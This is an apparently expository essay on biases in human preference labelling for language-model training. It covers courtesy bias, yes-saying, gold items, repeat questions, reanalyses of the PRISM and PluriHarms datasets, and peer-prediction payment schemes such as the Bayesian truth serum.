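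Suppose an annotator scores responses on a scale that ends at 100 and adds 20 points to everything the client's model writes. If two of its responses deserve 50 and 30, she reports 70 and 50. The difference is still 20, so a developer who uses only the difference loses no information. But if they deserve 90 and 70, she reports 100 and 90, and the difference shrinks to 10. If they deserve 95 and 85, both get 100 and the preference disappears. This affects good responses most, and recent models mainly produce good responses.

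The bonus doesn't cancel if only one response comes from the client. With a 20-point bonus, a client's response that deserves 60 gets 80 and beats a competitor's response that gets 70.

Yes-saying has a similar effect on approval questions. If 20% of annotators approve of everything and 40% of the others approve of a response, its approval rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, a majority even though most of the other annotators don't approve of it. A response that 70% of the others approve of gets 76%. The two responses stay in the same order, but any rule with a fixed threshold can give the wrong result. The Malaysian panel discussed earlier approved 65% of all responses, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell how much of this was yes-saying.

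Asking annotators "Which response is better?" avoids yes-saying because neither answer is a yes, while "Is the first response better?" allows it, even though the two questions seem equivalent.

### What a confusion matrix can and can't correct

Suppose a project compares a client's model with a competitor's, and one annotator tends to favour the client's. If her colleagues don't share this bias, the Dawid-Skene model can estimate it by comparing her votes with theirs. It then gives less weight to her votes for the client than to her votes for the competitor, just as it did for the annotator who tended to choose the second response.

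This works only if the developer codes the labels as "client" and "competitor". If the labels are "first" and "second" and the order is random, her bias favours each position equally often, so it looks like ordinary carelessness and the model just gives her less weight.

The correction fails if all the annotators lean the same way on the same pairs. Suppose the competitor's response is slightly better on 20% of pairs, but courtesy leads everyone to choose the client's response on those. The votes are unanimous, so the model infers that the client's response is better and corrects nothing. An annotator who resisted the pressure and judged every pair correctly would disagree with the consensus on 20% of them, and the model would estimate her accuracy at 80%.

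In theory, the model could learn from enough data that all annotators lean the same way if courtesy affected each of them independently, because the affected pairs would then have more divided votes than the rest. In practice, courtesy probably affects close pairs most, and those pairs are close for every annotator.

### Remedies

Hiding annotators' votes from each other is the easiest and best-supported remedy. Annotators should record their own answer before they see a colleague's vote, a suggested label or a discussion. They can still discuss the pair afterwards, but the project should keep their first votes and ask anyone who switched why they did. The same order works for AI help. A developer can also withhold the AI's suggested label on a random tenth of the pairs, and compare how often annotators choose that label with and without seeing it.

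If annotators tend to choose the second response, randomising the order stops that habit from favouring one model, but the habit still adds noise. Randomising the order has no effect on courtesy, which appeared in the Bangalore experiment even though the researchers had done this.

Blinding the source removes the cue that caused the Bangalore result. Dell and colleagues similarly advise interviewers to distance themselves from any particular design. Removing a model's name may not be enough, because experienced annotators can recognise a model by its headings or its style of refusal. A developer can check for this by asking some annotators to guess who made the model. Blinding also can't remove a shared preference among annotators for flattering or long answers, because they are responding to the text itself.

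Tie options are less effective than they look. In the first experiment, the men in Bangalore could correctly answer that the two clips looked the same, but only 28% did. A tie option still lets people who see no difference answer honestly, which HelpSteer2-Preference's six-point scale did not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers, and argue that people without an opinion often answer anyway to be cooperative. Offering "no difference" and "can't judge" separately would be worthwhile, since only the first is a judgement. But someone could also choose either option to avoid offending a client.

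Asking the same question twice catches a different problem, which is inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at inconsistent answers in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. The choice of annotators therefore affects the labels a lot, but this result doesn't show that the filtered labels are closer to what people think. Such a filter could even make deference worse, because an annotator who always picks what she thinks the client wants is perfectly consistent and stays in the pool, while people with weaker but sincere preferences are removed. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that annotators who read "helpful" as "informative" give stable answers and pass a consistency check.

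Reversing the question is better suited to detecting yes-saying. Half the annotators could answer "Is this response acceptable?" and the other half "Is there anything wrong with this response?" If 70% say yes to the first and 50% say yes to the second, the total of 120% suggests that some annotators agree with whatever they read. The two questions aren't exact opposites, so a total slightly above 100% is only weak evidence of yes-saying.

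Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to correct for differences in how people use the same scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people to rate their own situation and then that of several invented people on the same scale. In the raw answers, people in China appeared to have more say in government than people in Mexico. The order reversed once the researchers placed each person's answer relative to their ratings of the invented people.

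For preference labels, every annotator could score the same three reference responses. Suppose one annotator gives them 40, 60 and 80, and gives a new response 70. A more generous annotator gives the references 55, 75 and 95, and the new response 85. Both place the new response between the second and third references, so they agree even though their scores for it differ by 15 points. This method would be useful for datasets built on ratings, such as HelpSteer2.

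The method assumes that annotators treat the references like any other response. If an annotator adds 20 points to the client's response but not to the references, the adjusted score still contains the whole bonus, so the references need to be as anonymous as the other responses. References also can't separate responses that both get the maximum score. If a generous annotator gives 100 to both the best reference and the new response, her scores don't show which she thought was better. And if all annotators like flattery, they will all score a flattering response above a plain reference, even after adjustment.

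Another remedy is to make criticism easier. *You Can Always Do Better!* (2018) examines the use of social proof (evidence of what other people think) to influence participants' responses in usability tests. Polite people may feel freer to complain if they hear that others have. That could work well in an interview meant to collect faults, but in a preference project it would give every annotator the same hint, so their votes would no longer be independent.

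## What can test an annotator besides agreement with others?

Annotators can agree because they share a habit or an influence, and votes alone can't always reveal this. A developer can get other evidence by using questions with known answers, asking the same question twice, or asking annotators to predict what other people will say.

### Gold items

A gold item is a pair for which the developer has already decided which response is better. The developer mixes these pairs into the ordinary work and counts how often each annotator gives the expected answer. This can show whether a panel usually picks the better or the worse response, which agreement rates cannot show. It can also expose annotators who agree only because they accept the same suggestion.

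Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say that a gold item in preference data should have a highly certain answer and look like all the other items. They used a reward model to choose such items and tried them on workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. The gold items revealed the workers' behaviour better than the usual survey check, which tests whether people follow an instruction hidden in a question.

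Much of the same team shows why certainty matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If a careful annotator would choose the gold answer with probability p, then:

P(annotator gives the gold answer) = (1 + (2p − 1) × η) / 2

The table compares an annotator who is careful on every pair with one who is careful on 80% of them. The last column gives the number of gold items needed for the difference between them to reach two standard errors.

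| p | Careful on every pair | Careful on 80% of pairs | Gold items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | About 60 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 74% | About 210 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 58% | About 2,400 |

Randomly chosen pairs make poor gold items because many contain two responses that are close in quality. Liu and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets, including HelpSteer, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. A company that assesses its annotators weekly would have to check a few hundred of the roughly 1,000 labels each person produces. If it had the budget for that many expert checks, it could have the experts label the data instead.

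Clear gold items, however, can fail to identify annotators who judge close pairs badly. In the multiplier model, an annotator with α = 0.5 passes nearly every check on pairs with a large score gap. With a gap of 2, she picks the better response 73% of the time, while an annotator with α = 1 does so 88% of the time. This makes the two easier to tell apart, but the better annotator also fails about one check in eight.

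Annotators may also take just enough care to reach a pass mark if the company pays a bonus for reaching it. In Liu and colleagues' model, the company's loss under such a bonus, compared with perfect monitoring, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked items. Checking 400 items instead of 100 therefore cuts the loss to about 44% of its earlier size. If pay instead rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the same increase cuts it to 25%.

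### When the gold answer is a matter of taste

A gold item about taste tests whether an annotator shares the taste of the person who wrote it. Suppose the writer prefers long responses, and an annotator who reads carefully prefers the short one on 75% of the gold pairs. She would match the gold answer 25% of the time if she always read carefully, and 50% of the time if she tossed a coin. Her score would therefore fall as she read more of the pairs carefully, and a bonus based on that score would pay her more for guessing.

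This is less of a problem if the label stands for the developer's own policy, as it did for InstructGPT. Agreement with OpenAI's researchers was one of four criteria for choosing its annotators, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company or others might value. A gold item about tone or length would penalise annotators for following that instruction. Such a project can still use gold items in which one response clearly fails, for example because it is in the wrong language.

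Gold items chosen with a reward model still reflect human taste. If the model was trained on judgements from people who favoured long responses, it will probably be most certain about pairs in which the better response is the longer one. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing equal numbers of gold pairs where the longer response is better and where the shorter one is.

Gold items are also awkward when the annotators are a chatbot's ordinary users, who didn't agree to be tested. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead models how users choose between two responses, estimates their attentiveness with an EM algorithm and uses the estimates to filter the data. It reports better alignment after filtering in its experiments, but it again infers attentiveness from the choices themselves.

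### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions need neither an answer key nor a shared taste. In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator gives the same answer twice with probability:

(1 + η × (1 − δ)) / 2

Here δ measures how unstable a careful annotator's preferences are, from 0 if she always repeats her answer to 1 if her second answer is a coin toss. If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful repeats her answer 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time, so repeats are as informative as very clear gold items.

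Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, but the limited evidence on chatbot responses suggests it may be large. In the small study described at the start, ten people repeated 68% of their choices after three days. Even if they were all careful every time, this implies a δ of 0.64. The two repeat rates would then be 68% and 64%, and a developer would need about 700 repeats per person to tell them apart. Repeating a pair within the same session would give higher rates, partly because people remember what they chose.

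The model also assumes that a careless annotator chooses at random each time, but many careless people follow a habit instead. The next table assumes that careful annotators make mistakes on 5% of pairs, that the longer response is better in half the factual gold items, and that the author of the taste items always prefers the longer response. The developer swaps the order of the responses when repeating a pair.

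| Annotator | Passes factual gold items | Passes taste gold items | Repeats her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, likes long responses | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Careful, likes short responses | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the second response | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer one, unread | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Swapping the order of the responses when an item is repeated catches the annotator who always picks the second one. Without the swap, she would have given the same answer on every repeat. The annotator who picks the longer response without reading gets the best scores on the taste items and the repeats, and you can tell only from the factual items that she isn't judging the content.

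### How unstable are the ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in two existing datasets for unstable judgements, which may arise when people answer without an opinion or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They used text embeddings to find near-duplicate prompts that the same person had rated, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

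| Dataset | Near-duplicate pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Both counts include differences that may be reasonable. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same response as well as a matching prompt. In the rest, the responses differed, and the annotator may have thought one was better.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. The median probably comes from a much larger pool listed in an appendix, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. That pool may consist largely of different models' responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

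In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, not responses, from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts among the 150. They judged that the prompts in three pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four pairs, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic cruelty to an animal.

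On those four pairs, annotators rated the expected prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The headline count of 240 inconsistencies seems to include all of these correct distinctions. Without them, the count is about 134 of 673, or 20%.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On these, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing the automatic shutdown. But the average ratings of these two prompts also differed by 15 points, so many annotators may have seen a real difference between them. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

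### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM pairs down to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator had no real preference | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello" that offered help | 10, 50, 100 |
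| The annotator formed a preference on the spot | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| The measurement went wrong | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| The annotator had a real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These cases don't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for differing by at least 15 points. The causes assigned to them are also interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as having no real preference behind them, but one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content.

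Some of the changes may also be due to PRISM's design. Participants saw up to four responses to their opening message at once, so the same greeting could reasonably score lower beside three warmer ones than beside three worse ones. Scores can also change while preferences stay the same. Someone who gave the Kanye West answer 87 and later 54 might have preferred it to the same alternative both times. The results are therefore stronger evidence against trusting single ratings than against trusting pairwise labels.

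### Are consistent annotators stricter?

The most striking result concerns PluriHarms, where more consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of less consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't measure consistency with repeated questions here. They used three language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme with at least five prompts:

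inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of as many of her ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and her average harm rating was −0.65.

But people should give different ratings to different prompts on the same theme. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and chose the final 150 prompts from these. The average human rating rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59). An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and an invasive one 80 may be judging as the dataset's creators intended, but the gap between her ratings raises her inconsistency ratio.

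The end of the scale may also affect the ratio. Someone who rates everything 100 would count as perfectly consistent in a check for variation, though her ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero). For a less extreme case, suppose two annotators see the same differences between ten prompts, five from a mild theme and five from a harmful one. The second annotator is stricter and rates each prompt 30 points higher than the first does, up to the maximum of 100.

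| | First annotator | Stricter annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, mild theme | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| Ratings, harmful theme | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Average rating | 55 | 79 |
| Ratio, mild theme | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Ratio, harmful theme | 0.27 | 0.04 |

On the harmful theme, the stricter annotator looks about seven times as consistent, but only because her ratings hit the top of the scale. On the mild theme she looks less consistent, because the ceiling reduced the overall variance in her ratings. Her average ratio over the two themes is 0.26, almost the same as the other annotator's 0.27. A ceiling could therefore explain part of the 13.2-point gap if harmful themes outweigh mild ones in the analysis. Repeating the analysis on themes with average ratings near 50 would show how much of the gap remains.

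### How many labels does filtering change?

If the ratio favours strict annotators, filtering by it will relabel borderline prompts as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

Their appendix supports a lower number. Filtering out the less consistent half of the annotators flipped the label on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only that less consistent half flipped it on 11. The headline figure seems to add the two experiments together, which gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%.

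Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model. It might not, because the ratio may partly measure how strict annotators are or how well they tell prompts apart.

Real repeats would be a better basis for such a test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats are enough to spot someone who chooses at random, because she would give the same answer about 10 times, while a careful annotator would do so about 18 times. But they aren't enough to detect someone who is careless on one pair in five. At a rate of 5% to 8%, HelpSteer2's annotators, who judged about 75 pairs each, would have received only four to six repeats.

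### The answer that is more popular than expected

Gold items and repeated items test individual annotators. Annotators' predictions of how others will answer can also show when a majority is wrong. McCoy and Prelec (2017) use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*. Many people think it is, but the capital is Harrisburg.

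Suppose annotators compare two responses that name these two cities, and 60% choose Philadelphia. They also predict what percentage will choose it, and their average prediction is 75%. Harrisburg gets the other 40%, more than the 25% they expected, so the surprisingly popular rule picks Harrisburg.

To see why this works, suppose everyone would choose Philadelphia if it were the capital, but only 60% would if it weren't, because the other 40% would know better. Suppose also that, before using what they know, people consider both cases equally likely. Someone who chooses Philadelphia then gives it a 1 / (1 + 0.6) = 62.5% probability of being the capital, and expects its share of the vote to be 0.625 × 100% + 0.375 × 60% = 85%. Someone who knows the capital is Harrisburg expects 60%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60% = 75%.

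The rule can work even when most people are wrong, but only if an answer attracts more votes when it is right than it would if it were wrong. Philadelphia would have got 100% of the votes if it were the capital, so a share of 60% is evidence against it. McCoy and Prelec cite an earlier proof that, under certain formal conditions, votes and predictions together always reveal the best answer, whereas votes alone may not.

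Real people are less predictable, so McCoy and Prelec built a statistical model that allows for errors in their predictions. It gives a probability for each answer instead of picking one, and can estimate people's expertise when they answer several questions. McCoy and Prelec compared it with other probabilistic models, including a Bayesian version of cultural consensus theory. That version can treat a widespread mistake as the correct answer, as it did with the *Spartacus* question. They report that their model performed well on data from seven studies, with questions that ranged from pricing artworks to diagnosing skin lesions.

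These questions have correct answers, and there seems to be no published trial of the rule with preference labels. A trial would need large panels. When 60% of people favour one response, a 15-percentage-point difference between the vote and the prediction reaches two standard errors at about 43 votes, and most preference projects collect five or fewer votes per comparison.

### Can a majority be wrong about taste?

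Suppose the necklace question produces the same numbers. 60% of the annotators prefer the long response, and the annotators predict on average that 75% will. The surprisingly popular rule would choose the short response, which only 40% prefer. This doesn't correct an error, because the 60% aren't mistaken about their own taste, and the annotators have only overestimated how many people share it.

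The rule can also go wrong with norms. If 60% of a community finds a reply polite and people expect 75% to find it polite, the reply seems to follow the norm by both measures, but the rule would label it impolite. The rule makes more sense when there is a fact about the community's norms that only some annotators know. For example, most of a panel may come from elsewhere and guess that a phrase is harmless, while the few locals know it is rude and expect outsiders to miss this.

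Predictions can also help a developer distinguish informed dissent from carelessness, without relying on a correct answer. On the panel where 80% of annotators prefer blunt feedback and 20% prefer gentle feedback, a member of the minority might choose the gentle reply and predict that 80% of people will choose the blunt one. Her vote would look unreliable under the Dawid-Skene model, but her prediction is exactly right. Someone who clicks at random and always predicts 50% would be 30 points off. The test isn't perfect, since someone could also predict well by noticing that longer responses usually win.

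### Paying for honesty instead of conformity

Paying annotators for matching a randomly chosen colleague gives them a reason to hide unpopular views. If 80% of annotators prefer the blunt reply, an annotator in the minority who knows this has an 80% chance of being paid if she chooses it and a 20% chance if she answers truthfully. Annotators could do even better if they all chose the first response every time, because they would always match without reading anything.

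Researchers have designed payments that avoid these incentives, under the general name of peer prediction. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and a prediction of other people's answers. The payment rewards accurate predictions and also includes this score for the answer:

log(share of people who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

In the Philadelphia example, choosing Harrisburg scores log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and choosing Philadelphia scores log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. (Prelec's formula uses a geometric average of the predictions, but an ordinary average is close enough to show the idea.)

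Unlike the surprisingly popular rule, this payment also makes sense for personal questions. People seem to treat their own answers to such questions as evidence about everyone else. In a study McCoy and Prelec describe, about half the students said they would wear a "Repent" sign around campus. Those who would wear it predicted that 61% of others would too, while those who wouldn't predicted 30%.

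A willing student therefore expects 61% of people to say yes. If she also expects the two groups to predict 61% and 30%, she expects an average prediction of about 49%. Her expected score is then about 0.22 for saying yes and about −0.27 for saying no. An unwilling student who reasons the same way expects 0.14 for no and −0.27 for yes. Both students expect a higher score for telling the truth, even though the question has no single correct answer.

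Asking for a prediction with every label takes time, however. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for comparisons that needs only the choices. It uses three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, and works as follows:

1. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cleo compares C with A.
2. If Ana chooses A, she gains 2 if Ben chose C and loses 2 if Cleo chose C.
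3. If she chooses B, the gain and the loss swap places.

If Ana prefers A, she has some reason to think that A is good and B is poor, so she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. If the Bradley-Terry scores of A, C and B are 1, 0 and −1, Ben chooses C over B 73% of the time and Cleo chooses C over A 27% of the time. Ana's expected payment is then 2 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.92 for choosing A and −0.92 for choosing B.

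If everyone else always chooses the first response, or answers at random, Ana's expected payment is zero whatever she does. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, annotators earn more when they all report honestly than when they all follow any other strategy, except reporting the opposite of their preferences. That would earn them just as much, because no one can tell from the choices alone which direction is right.

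Chen and colleagues tested the payment on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of people would have received a positive payment for their real answers, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. To keep the group similar, the main test used only women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. Results for other groups, in an appendix, suggest that the method still works despite some differences between people.

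The payment scheme could still fail when tastes are sharply divided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 80% of annotators rank three replies blunt, balanced, gentle, and 20% rank them gentle, balanced, blunt. A member of the minority compares the blunt reply with the gentle one, and her payment depends on two random colleagues who compare the balanced reply with each of these. Her expected payment is −1.2 if she honestly chooses the gentle reply and +1.2 if she chooses the blunt one. The scheme no longer rewards annotators for not reading, but it still rewards her for conforming if she knows she is in the minority.

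A developer could avoid this by comparing her only with colleagues who share her norms, but would first have to identify them. Chen and colleagues propose a related method for social networks, which pays people for agreeing more with a friend than with a stranger. Labelling projects rarely know who their annotators' friends are, and friends are also most likely to share answers.
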